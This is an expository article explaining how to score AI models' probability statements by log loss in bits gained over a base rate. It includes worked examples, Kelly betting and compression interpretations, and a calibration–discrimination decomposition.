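# Scoring AI Probability Statements in Bits Gained over a Base Rate

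## The log score, entropy and the base rate

The logarithmic score grades probabilities once the outcomes are known. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, a formula turns the 70% and whether it rained into a number. The average of that number over many forecasts measures how good the forecaster's probabilities were. The method works just as well for AI models, which now attach probabilities to many claims. Anyone deciding how far to trust those probabilities can use the average as a single measure.

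A *statement* is a claim that is true or false and to which a model has attached a probability. Its *outcome* is whether it turned out true or false, under a rule that someone fixed beforehand. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which AI bots and people assign probabilities to such claims. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. Those points are based on the log score.

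When most statements are false, accuracy can favor a forecaster who always says "no". This measure seems simpler than the log score. It counts every probability of 50% or more as a "yes" and every lower one as a "no", then reports the share that were right. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, reports that 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic replied that a person who said "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. That person would have had higher accuracy than Finley despite missing all 51 tornadoes that occurred, 28 of which Finley had predicted.

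Accuracy also ignores most of the information in a probability. A model that gives every statement 2% and one that gives every statement 45% have the same accuracy. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions but never as the primary metric.

### Log loss in bits

*Log loss* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. If the model assigns probability q to a statement being true, the loss is −log₂ q when the statement is true and −log₂(1 − q) when it is false. Log loss is measured in bits, and a lower loss is better.

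| Stated probability | Log loss if true | Log loss if false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 3.322 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.644 |
| 1% | 6.644 | 0.014 |

Each halving of the probability given to the actual outcome adds one bit to the penalty. Raising the probability from 90% to 99% reduces the penalty by about 0.14 bits if the statement is true but increases it by 3.32 bits if the statement is false. The penalty is infinite when something given a probability of 0 happens.

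One reason to use a logarithm is that probabilities of independent events multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Suppose a model gives 90% and 80% to two independent statements and both are true. The losses are 0.152 and 0.322 bits, which add up to 0.474, the same as the loss for giving the pair a single probability of 72%. MacKay (2025) argues in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an elementary introduction to scoring, that the log score is the natural choice because independent events get the same result whether one scores them separately or together.

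The other reason comes from data compression. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, imagine two people who hold the same forecast, only one of whom knows what happened. The two agree on a code built from the forecast's probabilities, with short messages for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. Under the best such code, reporting the actual outcome takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the forecast gave that outcome. This is the information that the person with only the forecast lacked, so Roulston and Smith named the score "ignorance".

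The rule is older. The statistician I. J. Good lectured to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. The resulting paper, *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), suggests a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and notes its connection with information theory. Forecast researchers still cite Good for the rule, for example in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025).

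Many authors use the natural logarithm, and some drop the minus sign so that higher scores are better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* does both, and lists a score of −4.6 for a 99% forecast that turns out wrong. Dividing that score by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and changing the sign gives the 6.644 bits in the table.

### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. One such rule scores a forecaster by the probability it gave to the correct outcome. Metaculus illustrates this rule with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster that reports its true belief, one in six, expects a score of 0.72, but it would expect 0.80 if it reported 5% and 0.83 if it reported 0%. The best policy under this rule is to round every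 belief to 0 or 1, which brings back the defects of accuracy.

Log loss has no such loophole, and the proof takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes, strictly between 0 and 1, and q the one it states. The expected loss is

L(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

Differentiate with respect to q and put the result over a common denominator:

dL/dq = (q − p) / (q(1 − q) ln 2).

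The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on q − p. The expected loss falls as q rises towards p and increases once q passes p, so its only minimum is at q = p. (A forecaster who is certain, with p equal to 0 or 1, also does best by saying so.) Because every other answer has a higher expected loss, the rule is *strictly proper*. For the die, the expected losses are 0.78 bits for an answer of 5%, 0.65 for one in six and 0.72 for 30%.

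The algebra is the same whether p is the forecaster's belief or the event's real frequency. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) explain both readings. If p is the belief, the proof concerns honesty, because shading the answer can only worsen the score the forecaster expects. The second reading concerns accuracy, since over a long run a forecaster who has the real frequency right will beat one who has it wrong.

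Reporting real probabilities gives a forecaster the best expected log score, but not always the best chance of finishing first. A ranking by log loss is therefore not proper, even though log loss itself is. MacKay, whose mathematics department runs football prediction tournaments, points out that players in second or third place near the end do better to abandon their real probabilities and gamble on definite results. Paleka and colleagues describe the same weakness in AI benchmarks. Their example is a forecaster that thinks a presidential election is a coin toss and faces many questions that depend on the result. If it answers them all as though one side were sure to win, half the time it gets an excellent score, which gives it a much better chance of ranking first than honest answers would.

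### Entropy, and what a wrong probability adds

Suppose now that p is the real chance that a statement is true and that the model states exactly p. Its expected log loss is then

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

the *binary entropy* of p. It measures how uncertain the outcome is. A fair coin has the most, h(0.5) = 1 bit, and the figure drops as the odds become lopsided: h(0.2) = 0.722, h(0.1) = 0.469, h(0.01) = 0.081. Swapping true and false changes nothing, so h(0.9) is also 0.469.

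It is easy to slide from here to the claim that the expected log loss simply *is* the entropy. That holds only if the stated probability equals the true one, a condition that MacKay tucks into a parenthesis and that people readily forget. In general the expected loss is the *cross-entropy*, the L(q) of the proof above, and it splits into two parts:

L(q) = h(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

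The extra term D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy. It is never negative because, as already proved, L(q) equals h(p) at q = p and is higher for any other q. The figures below are for a statement whose true probability is 10%.

| Stated probability q | Entropy of the stated probability, h(q) | Expected log loss | Excess over h(0.1), the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.677 | 0.208 |
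| 10% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.722 | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.531 |

Mistaking the entropy of the model's own probabilities for its loss would cause a large error in the top row, where the model assigns 1%. The entropy there is 0.081 bits, but the loss is 0.677. In the 20% row, the entropy overstates the loss. The two agree in the 50% row only because either outcome gives a loss of one bit. The divergence is also asymmetric. Assigning 1% when the true probability is 10% adds 0.208 bits to the loss, while assigning 10% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.103.

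The entropy h(q) is the loss to expect from a model if its probabilities are right. Roulston and Smith use this as a consistency check, since the average loss over many forecasts should then equal their average entropy. A large mismatch suggests that the probabilities are wrong, but a match is only weak evidence of quality because a forecaster who always repeats the long-run average also passes.

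We can observe whether an individual statement came out true, but not its true probability p, so we cannot compute h(p). An average loss of 0.4 bits might therefore come from an excellent model on hard statements or a poor one on easy statements. Roulston and Smith concede that for this reason we can never tell when a forecasting model has become perfect. We can, however, compare two forecasters on the same statements.

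### Base rate, baseline and bits gained

The comparison is with a *baseline*, a reference forecast that takes no particular skill to produce. MacKay calls its author the "(lazy) forecaster to beat". The baseline usually gives every statement of a given kind the same probability, the *base rate*, which is the share of those statements that are true. If one statement in ten is true, the baseline gives each one a probability of 10%. Its loss is 3.322 bits on the true statements and 0.152 bits on the rest, an average of 0.469 bits. This is h(0.1), the *base-rate entropy*. The baseline's average loss equals the base-rate entropy only when the base rate is correct. A wrong base rate adds a divergence to the loss, as any wrong probability does.

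*Bits gained* is the baseline's average log loss per statement minus the model's. If a statement has true probability p, the baseline probability b has an expected loss of h(p) + D(p‖b), and the model's probability q has an expected loss of h(p) + D(p‖q). Subtracting cancels the unknown entropy h(p) and leaves D(p‖b) − D(p‖q). A positive figure means that the model's probabilities were, on the whole, closer to the truth than the base rate was. Zero means that the model scored the same as the base rate. A negative figure means that it scored worse, and there is no limit to how negative the figure can be. The gain cannot exceed the baseline's own loss, which is 0.469 bits per statement at a base rate of 10% and 0.081 at 1%.

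Roulston and Smith scored forecasts of whether the temperature at London's Heathrow airport would be above or below average for the time of year. Without a forecast, the two results are about equally likely, so the baseline loses 1 bit. Probabilities drawn from a European forecasting center's 51 parallel simulations lost about 0.63 bits up to three days ahead, a gain of 0.37. At nine days the loss reached 1 bit, so there was no gain. With a gain of 0.37 bits, a gambler who was offered even odds every day and split the whole stake between the two results in proportion to the forecast could expect to multiply it by 2 to the power 0.37, or grow it by 29%, with each bet.

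Metaculus publishes a version of the same figure called the Baseline score. Its baseline is 50% on every yes-or-no question and its unit is a hundredth of a bit, so an 80% forecast earns +68 points if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. With a 50% baseline, a forecaster gets credit just for knowing that an event is rare. Someone who gave the 1.8% base rate for each of Finley's forecasts would have averaged about +87 points without any idea where a tornado might strike.

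Bits gained measure something different from *calibration*, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it gives 70% are true. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing beyond the base rate. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecast is less well calibrated, since one in five of the front-runners won rather than one in ten, but it is more useful. It also has a lower log loss, 0.046 bits per statement compared with 0.081 for the uniform forecast, so it gains 0.035 bits over the base rate while the uniform forecast gains nothing.

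Finley's tornado forecasts also come out differently on the log score. Finley issued no probabilities, but we can derive them in hindsight from the record: a tornado followed 28% of the forecasts that called for one and 0.85% of those that did not. Using those probabilities, the average loss is 0.099 bits, against 0.131 for the base rate, a gain of 0.032 bits per forecast. This overstates Finley's gain a little, because the probabilities come from the same record used to score them. The critic's constant forecast of "no tornado" gains nothing if it means a 1.8% probability, and its loss becomes infinite at the first of the 51 tornadoes if it means 0%.

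## Computing the bits gained over a base rate

A spreadsheet is enough to compute the bits gained. Most of the work comes earlier, in settling what to count before anyone knows the outcomes. In order, the steps are:

1. Fix the statements and the rules for judging them. Each statement needs a condition that makes it true, a date, and a person or source that decides. If an evaluator drops awkward statements after seeing the outcomes, the average describes only the ones that remain.
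2. Fix the baseline's probability for each statement, usually the base rate (finding a fair one can be harder than everything else on this list). Lawson (2025), in *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal*, a plan for a forecasting contest played at US universities, has the organizers compute the baseline from weather models twelve hours before the players' deadline.
3. Record the model's probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. If the model may revise them, decide in advance which version counts. Metaculus normally averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, but it also has "spot" scores, which use only the forecast standing at one set moment.
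4. For each statement, take the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, divide it by the probability that the baseline gave to the same outcome, and take the base-2 logarithm.
5. Average the results over all the statements.

If the model gives a statement probability q and the baseline gives it b, step 4 comes to

gain = log₂(q / b) if the statement is true,

gain = log₂((1 − q) / (1 − b)) if it is false.

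The easiest mistake to make is using q/b for both outcomes. The average of these gains equals the baseline's average log loss minus the model's, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms.

A gain of one bit means that the model gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the baseline did. *Information scoring*, an online introduction, illustrates this with a party game. The host draws one of twelve names from a hat, and three of the names belong to Canadian men. A guest gives 25% to "the winner is a Canadian man", which is true. The host whispers that the winner is a man, which leaves six names, and the guest's probability rises to 50%, a gain of one bit. A second guest, who also hears that the winner isn't Frank, an American, reaches 60%, a gain of 1.26 bits. If the winner had been another of the American men, the first guest's hint would have lowered the probability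 of the right answer from 75% to 50%, a loss of 0.58 bits. Accurate information can therefore lower the score on a single statement, which is one reason to average over many.

The gain from a single forecast can be much larger when the baseline probability is low. In one worked example from *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), the baseline gives a certain level of storm risk a probability of 3.2%. If that level occurs, a forecast that gave it 67.5% gains 4.4 bits, and a forecast that gave it 1% loses 1.7 bits.

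### A worked example: Model A

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 statements turn out true, and the evaluators know the 20% base rate beforehand. Model A assigns a probability of 60% to 20 of the statements, 12 of which are true, and 10% to the other 80, 8 of which are true.

| Model A's probability | Outcome | Statements | Model ÷ baseline | Gain on each (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
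| 60% | True | 12 | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | +1.585 | +19.02 |
| 60% | False | 8 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 | −1 | −8.00 |
| 10% | True | 8 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 | −1 | −8.00 |
| 10% | False | 72 | 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125 | +0.170 | +12.23 |
| All | | 100 | | +0.153 on average | +15.25 |

The log losses give the same answer. Model A's losses add up to 56.94 bits, an average of 0.569 per statement. The baseline's add up to 72.19 bits, an average of 0.722, which is the base-rate entropy h(0.2). The difference is 0.153 bits per statement.

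The average gain depends on what the total is divided by. Seismologists use the same measure, but Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues report the gain per earthquake in their tests of earthquake models for California. If we divided Model A's 15.25 bits by the 20 true statements instead of all 100, the gain would be 0.763 bits, five times as large for the same forecasts.

Bits gained can also compare two models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores language models by squared error, separates the question of whether a model beats the base rate from the question of whether a different model does better on the same questions. With bits, the difference between the two models' gains answers the second question. If another model gains 0.103 bits on Model A's 100 statements, Model A is 0.05 bits better. This difference would be the same with any other baseline, because the baseline's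 loss cancels.

### A bit as a saving in compression

Log loss is also the length of a message, as in Roulston and Smith's example of two people who share a forecast. Sending all 100 outcomes as a plain list of yeses and noes takes 100 bits. A code built on the base rate takes about 72 bits, and one built on Model A's probabilities takes about 57. The difference between the two codes, roughly 15 bits, is the total gain in the table.

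A false statement that Model A rated at 10% has a log loss of 0.152 bits, but a message can't be shorter than one bit. The sender therefore encodes the whole list as a single number. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe the standard method, arithmetic coding, in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and splits it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first statement. If Model A gives that statement 60% and it is true, the sender keeps the 60% of the interval that stands for "true". If the model gives the second statement 10% and it is false, the sender keeps 90% of what remained, leaving an interval of width 0.54. After 100 statements, the width is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes.

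The sender then transmits a binary fraction that identifies the final interval. A narrower interval takes more digits, about −log₂ of its width, which equals the sum of the log losses. *Lossless Compression* (2025) puts the overhead at typically less than 2 bits for a whole sequence. The real messages would therefore typically take at most 58 bits with Model A's code and 74 with the base rate's.

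The saving assumes that the receiver already has the model's probabilities. If the sender also had to say which 20 of the 100 statements Model A rated at 60%, that would take about 69 bits, over four times the saving. Sending the model itself would take far more bits. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. With the model included, the message was 14 times as large as the original text. Bits gained measure how good the probabilities are, without counting the bits needed to send them or the model that produced them.

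### A bit as growth in a gambler's money

The betting interpretation comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still offering even odds. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler stakes everything and doubles the money each time, a growth rate of one bit per game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected winnings, but the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. Kelly therefore looked for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. With a wire that is right 80% of the time, that stake is 60% of the gambler's money on each game, which yields 0.278 bits, or 21% growth, per game.

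In general, the gambler splits all the money in proportion to the probabilities, as in the bet on Heathrow's temperature. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from the 20% base rate. A winning bet on "true" then returns 5 times the stake (1/0.2), and a winning bet on "false" returns 1.25 times (1/0.8). When Model A gives a statement 60%, the gambler puts 60% of the money on "true" and 40% on "false". If the statement is true, the money is multiplied by 0.6 × 5 = 3. If it is false, the money is multiplied by 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. For a 10% statement, the multipliers are 0.5 if true and 1.125 if false. These four multipliers are the ratios in Model A's table, and their logarithms are the gains in bits. Over the 100 statements, the gambler's money grows about 39,000-fold, or by a factor of 2 to the power 0.153 (1.11) per statement.

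In Kelly's setup, the odds affect how much the gambler makes but not which bet is best. Let p be the probability of an outcome, s the share of the money staked on it and o the multiple that the bookmaker pays. The expected growth rate is the sum over outcomes of p log₂(s × o), which separates into the sum of p log₂ s and the sum of p log₂ o. The gambler controls only the first sum. That sum is minus the expected log loss of a forecaster who states s as the probability, so it is highest when s equals p, for the same reason that the log score is proper. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on football betting, gives a formula for the growth rate that is identical to the one for the expected bits gained, with the odds as the baseline.

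The 11% is a geometric average. The ordinary average of Model A's 100 multipliers is 1.25, but a gambler who expected 25% growth per statement would end up with much less, because a halving cancels a doubling. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that a forecast whose average loss is 3 bits lower puts 2³ = 8 times more probability on the outcome "on average", which is also a geometric average.

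The 11% is not a prediction of profit, because it requires the gambler to reinvest the winnings, and so the bets must be settled one after another. Kelly notes that someone who may bet only one dollar a week, with no reinvesting, should put it all on the bet with the highest expected return. Real bookmakers also keep a margin, about 5.3% in the football odds that Grady and colleagues used. A margin of that size would remove about half of Model A's growth for a gambler who kept staking everything, and Kelly shows that a gambler facing a margin should hold some money back.

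MacKay adds that Kelly betting is risky for anyone who overestimates their edge. If only 30% of the statements that Model A rated at 60% had been true, it would have been right to put them above the 20% base rate, but it would have lost an average of 0.22 bits on them (0.3 × 1.585 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.22). Cautious gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. At fair odds, staking half the recommended amount has the same effect as stating 40%, halfway between the model's probability and the base rate. Model A would then have gained an average of 0.01 bits.

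The gambler's money can also represent credibility. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, points out that such a bet multiplies a forecaster's money by the same ratio that Bayes' theorem uses to update belief in a forecaster. Someone who initially thought Model A and the base rate equally likely to give the right probabilities would end up favoring Model A by about 39,000 to 1. These odds compare only those two candidates and don't show how much the 0.153 might change with another hundred statements.

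### What the average hides

Very different records can produce the same 0.153 bits. A model could repeat the base rate on 92 of the 100 statements and give 75% to the other eight, all of which are true. It would gain 1.907 bits on each of the eight and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.153. This model would never do worse than the baseline, while Model A does worse on 16 statements.

A small positive average can also come from many small gains and a few large losses. Suppose Model A had given its 80 unlikely statements a probability of 2% instead of 10%. Its gain on each of the 72 false ones would rise from 0.170 bits to 0.293, and its loss on each of the 8 true ones would rise from 1 bit to 3.32. The model would still beat the baseline on 84 statements out of 100, and on most of them by more than before, but its average gain would drop to 0.055 bits. At 1%, the average would be slightly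 negative. At 2%, the gambler would lose nine tenths of their money on each of the 8 true statements.

Metaculus' figures suggest the same pattern. As of November 2023, the median Baseline score on its yes-or-no questions was +17, or 0.17 bits over a 50% baseline, while the average was only +13. A minority of heavy losses would pull the average below the median in this way. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits scores to between −897 and +99.9, but one worst-possible score still cancels almost nine of the best possible ones. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that no single number can show why a forecast lost skill. An evaluator who publishes the average gain should therefore also publish the individual gains, or at least the number of losses and the size of the largest.

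The average score also doesn't show which forecaster revised their probabilities first. Beuoy gives the example of Bob and Alice, who estimate the home team's chance of winning a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob's estimates are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the home team wins, both have an average log loss of 0.66 bits. But if they bet against each other throughout the game using Kelly's rule, starting with $50 each, Bob loses $9.45 to Alice because she moved to each new estimate a quarter before he did.

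## Separating calibration from discrimination

The average gain also depends on both calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well a model separates true statements from false ones. A model that gave 20% to all 100 statements in Model A's example would be perfectly calibrated but gain 0 bits, like the uniform forecast for the conclave. Model A is also perfectly calibrated, since 12 of the 20 statements it rated at 60% are true, as are 8 of the 80 it rated at 10%. Its average gain of 0.153 bits therefore comes entirely from discrimination.

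A second hypothetical model, Model B, sorts the 100 statements into the same two groups as Model A, but assigns 90% where Model A assigns 60%, and 2% where Model A assigns 10%. A reader could pick out the 20 likelier statements equally well from either model's answers. But Model B's log losses total 75.65 bits, compared with 72.19 for the base rate, so it gains −0.035 bits per statement. The gambler who multiplied their money 39,000-fold with Model A's probabilities would lose 91% of their starting money with Model B's.

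### Splitting the gain in two

If a statement has true probability p, and the baseline assigns it probability b and the model q, the expected gain is D(p‖b) − D(p‖q). We can't observe p, but for a group of statements we can use the share that turned out true in its place.

Put all the statements to which the model gave the same probability into one group. Let group k contain n_k of the N statements, let q_k be the probability the model gave them, and let f_k be the share of them that are true. The model's average loss in the group is

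−f_k log₂ q_k − (1 − f_k) log₂(1 − q_k) = h(f_k) + D(f_k‖q_k).

This is the cross-entropy formula with f_k in place of p. On the same statements the baseline loses h(f_k) + D(f_k‖b). Subtracting cancels h(f_k), and weighting each group by its size gives

bits gained = Σ (n_k/N) D(f_k‖b) − Σ (n_k/N) D(f_k‖q_k).

The first sum is the discrimination, which is large when the shares of true statements in the groups are far from the base rate. The second sum is the *miscalibration loss*, the bits lost because the stated probabilities differ from those shares. Neither sum can be negative. If the baseline is not the actual base rate, the first sum also includes the baseline's error.

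Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological forecasts should be evaluated using information theory*, present the same split for flood and river forecasts. They call the first term correct information and the second wrong information. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits this way, with a different measure of distance for each score.

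| Model B's probability | Statements | Share true | Discrimination (bits) | Miscalibration cost (bits) | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 60% | 0.551 | 0.449 | +0.102 |
| 2% | 80 | 10% | 0.053 | 0.122 | −0.069 |
| All | 100 | 20% | 0.153 | 0.187 | −0.035 |

(The last row is 0.1525 − 0.1871 = −0.0346 before rounding.) Model B has the same discrimination as Model A, because discrimination depends only on how a model groups the statements, not on the probability it gives each group. A model that gave 0% to every true statement and 100% to every false one would have the highest possible discrimination, 0.722 bits, but would lose infinitely many bits to miscalibration.

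A better-informed model can therefore score worse than a less-informed one. Model B has all the information in the base rate and more, but scores below it. Bröcker shows that a better-informed forecast is guaranteed to score at least as well on average if it is calibrated, but not otherwise.

The averages do not reveal Model B's problem. Its stated probabilities average 19.6%, almost exactly the 20% of statements that are true, because it overrates the likely statements and underrates the unlikely ones, and the two errors nearly cancel. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call this match between the averages global balance and point out that it is much weaker than calibration.

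### Recovering the loss by remapping

Someone who knows that 60% of Model B's "90%" statements and 10% of its "2%" statements come true can read each 90% as 60% and each 2% as 10%. This *recalibration* makes Model B equivalent to Model A. It removes the loss from miscalibration and raises the gain from −0.035 to 0.153 bits. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures miscalibration the same way, as a model's average loss minus the loss it would have after the best possible remapping of its probabilities.

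People often remap forecasts without noticing. Weijs and colleagues describe a forecaster who announces that a river will stay 10 cm below the top of an embankment. Taken literally, this forecast gives a flood zero probability, so the loss is infinite if the river overflows. A sensible listener still assumes some chance of a flood.

The evaluator must fit the remapping on data other than the statements being scored. If Model B had given a different probability to each of the 100 statements, a remapping fitted to the same outcomes could send every true statement to 100% and every false one to 0%. The loss would then be zero even if the model could not tell true statements from false ones. Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts had a milder form of this problem when their probabilities came from the same record used to score them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*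 reports that splitting a score calculated from a sample generally overstates what recalibration could achieve.

Suppose instead that the evaluator has a separate set of 100 statements. Of the 20 that Model B rated at 90%, 14 were true, and of the 80 that it rated at 2%, 6 were true. The remapping then changes 90% to 70% and 2% to 7.5%. Applied to the original statements, it produces a gain of 0.141 bits, recovering 0.176 of the 0.187 bits lost to miscalibration. Berta and colleagues prove that a remapping fitted on separate data understates this loss on average, as it does here, because no fitted remapping can beat the best one. Fitting and scoring on the same data overstates the loss. They also show that no estimator is free of bias, even in the simplest setting.

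Remapping also can't separate statements to which the model gave the same probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado imagine two equally common kinds of case, one true 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a model that gives every case a probability of 50%. The model is perfectly calibrated and loses 1 bit per case. A model that gave 90% to the first kind and 10% to the second would lose only 0.469 bits per case, but no remapping of 50% can achieve this. For the same reason, they recommend remappings that correct the probabilities without reversing the order of any two.

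A remapping may also stop working when the statements change. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) criticizes a commercial AI model whose maker advertises calibrated probabilities. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive very different mail. The model gives both the same probability for the same message, so it may be calibrated for one company and not for the other. Molas suggests recalibrating on one's own labeled examples and thinks a few hundred can be enough to fit a simple curve. That is plausible for a curve with two parameters, but much less so for a more flexible one.

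### Comparing stated entropy with actual loss

In Roulston and Smith's consistency check, a model's average stated entropy should equal its average loss. Model B's average stated entropy is 0.207 bits (0.469 for each 90% statement and 0.141 for each 2% statement), but its average loss is 0.756 bits, a clear sign of overconfidence. Model A's average stated entropy and average loss are both 0.569 bits.

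The gap of 0.55 bits between Model B's loss and its stated entropy is almost three times the loss due to miscalibration. Remapping lowers the loss by 0.187 bits, to 0.569, and closes the rest of the gap by raising the stated entropy by 0.362 bits.

Passing the check proves little. The constant base-rate forecast passes, as does any other calibrated forecast on average: *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* defines a forecast's "self-score" as its score against outcomes drawn from the forecast itself, and this has no miscalibration term. But some badly calibrated forecasts pass too. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study how far to trust a model's stated entropy as an estimate of its loss. For a group with stated probability q and share true f, their formula for the gap between loss and stated entropy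 becomes

(f − q) log₂((1 − q)/q).

The logarithm is zero at q = 50%, so a model that always says 50% passes whatever the outcomes are.

The formula also allows errors to cancel, because the gap can be positive or negative. Suppose a model gives 80% to half of its statements, of which 70% are true, and 20% to the other half, of which 10% are true. Every probability it states is ten points too high, but the gap is +0.2 bits in the first half and −0.2 bits in the second. The model's average stated entropy and average loss are therefore exactly equal, at 0.722 bits, and it passes.

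Computing the gap separately for each stated probability removes this cancellation, though not the blind spot at 50%. Gollakota and colleagues extend the idea to other ways of dividing the statements. They prove that if someone can use facts about each case to predict a model's losses better than its stated entropy does, the model is miscalibrated on some identifiable part of the cases. For example, a model's "70%" statements might come true 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time in physics and 50% in law. In their experiments, the advantage of such loss predictors grew with the miscalibration within subgroups.

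### Entropy calibration in language models

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applies the same check to the probabilities a language model uses to generate text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model is entropy calibrated if the average entropy of the text it generates equals its average log loss on human-written text.

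The experiments covered four model families, all released by 2024, with up to about 70 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Cao and colleagues compared the model's entropy at each step with its loss at the same point in the human text, averaging over 5,000 examples. The loss stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy started close to the loss and then climbed well above it. These models therefore have too much entropy, unlike Model B, which has too little.

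Errors accumulate because a model always continues human text in training, but when it generates, it continues its own slightly faulty text, and each fault makes the next one more likely.

Larger models had nearly the same problem on the two kinds of prose. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large would have a gap only about 11% smaller. On code the power was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would cut the gap by about half. Cao and colleagues had predicted this kind of difference from a simplified model in which a token seen only once in training derails the text. Prose has so many rare words that more training data keeps adding new ones, while the frequencies of tokens in code fall off faster.

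The usual remedies reduce the entropy but raise the loss. One is to lower the "temperature", which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Another is instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The largest models had too little entropy after this training. Cao and colleagues prove that the trade-off between entropy and loss can be avoided. Adjusting each token's probability by the predicted entropy of what would follow could close the gap without raising the loss, but this procedure is far too slow to use.

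None of this shows whether claims that a model gives a 10% chance turn out to be true one time in ten. The study concerns token probabilities, and a model can write rambling prose and still put good probabilities on claims, or the reverse. Tests of current models on claims with known outcomes address that question directly.

### How grouping changes the answer

The bits gained don't depend on how the statements are grouped, but their split into discrimination and miscalibration cost does. Groups that are too small inflate both terms. Imagine a model whose only information is a base rate of 20%. It assigns each of twenty slightly different probabilities, all close to 20%, to five statements at random. By luck, some groups of five will contain no true statements and others two or three. If every statement has an independent 20% chance of being true, the measured discrimination averages 0.173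 bits, more than Model A's. The measured miscalibration cost is inflated by the same amount, so the gain is still about zero. With groups of 20 statements, the inflation drops to about 0.04 bits. Weijs and colleagues warn that the split is meaningful only when every group has enough data.

Models often state many different probabilities, so evaluators usually group them into ranges, or bins. The most common summary of calibration, the *expected calibration error*, is the average absolute gap between the mean stated probability and the share of statements that are true in each bin, weighted by bin size. For Model B, with one bin for each of its two answers, the gaps are 30 and 8 percentage points and the error is 12.4 points. If all 100 statements go into a single bin, the mean stated probability is 19.6% and the share true is 20%, so the error falls to 0.4 points. Wide bins can hide almost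 all of a model's miscalibration.

Narrow bins, by contrast, overstate miscalibration. Berta and colleagues note that the binned error tends to be too high because it counts chance differences as miscalibration. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes the choice of bin width as an unavoidable trade-off between statistical confidence and the ability to see how calibration varies with the stated probability. Smoothing the data instead involves the same trade-off. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate a squared version of the error without assumptions about the model.

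Even a perfect estimate of the expected calibration error would be a poor guide to the bits lost. Stating 2% for events that happen 10% of the time and stating 50% for events that happen 58% of the time both count as errors of 8 points, but the first loses 0.122 bits per statement and the second 0.019. The expected calibration error also doesn't measure discrimination, so a forecast that always states the base rate gets the best possible score, zero.

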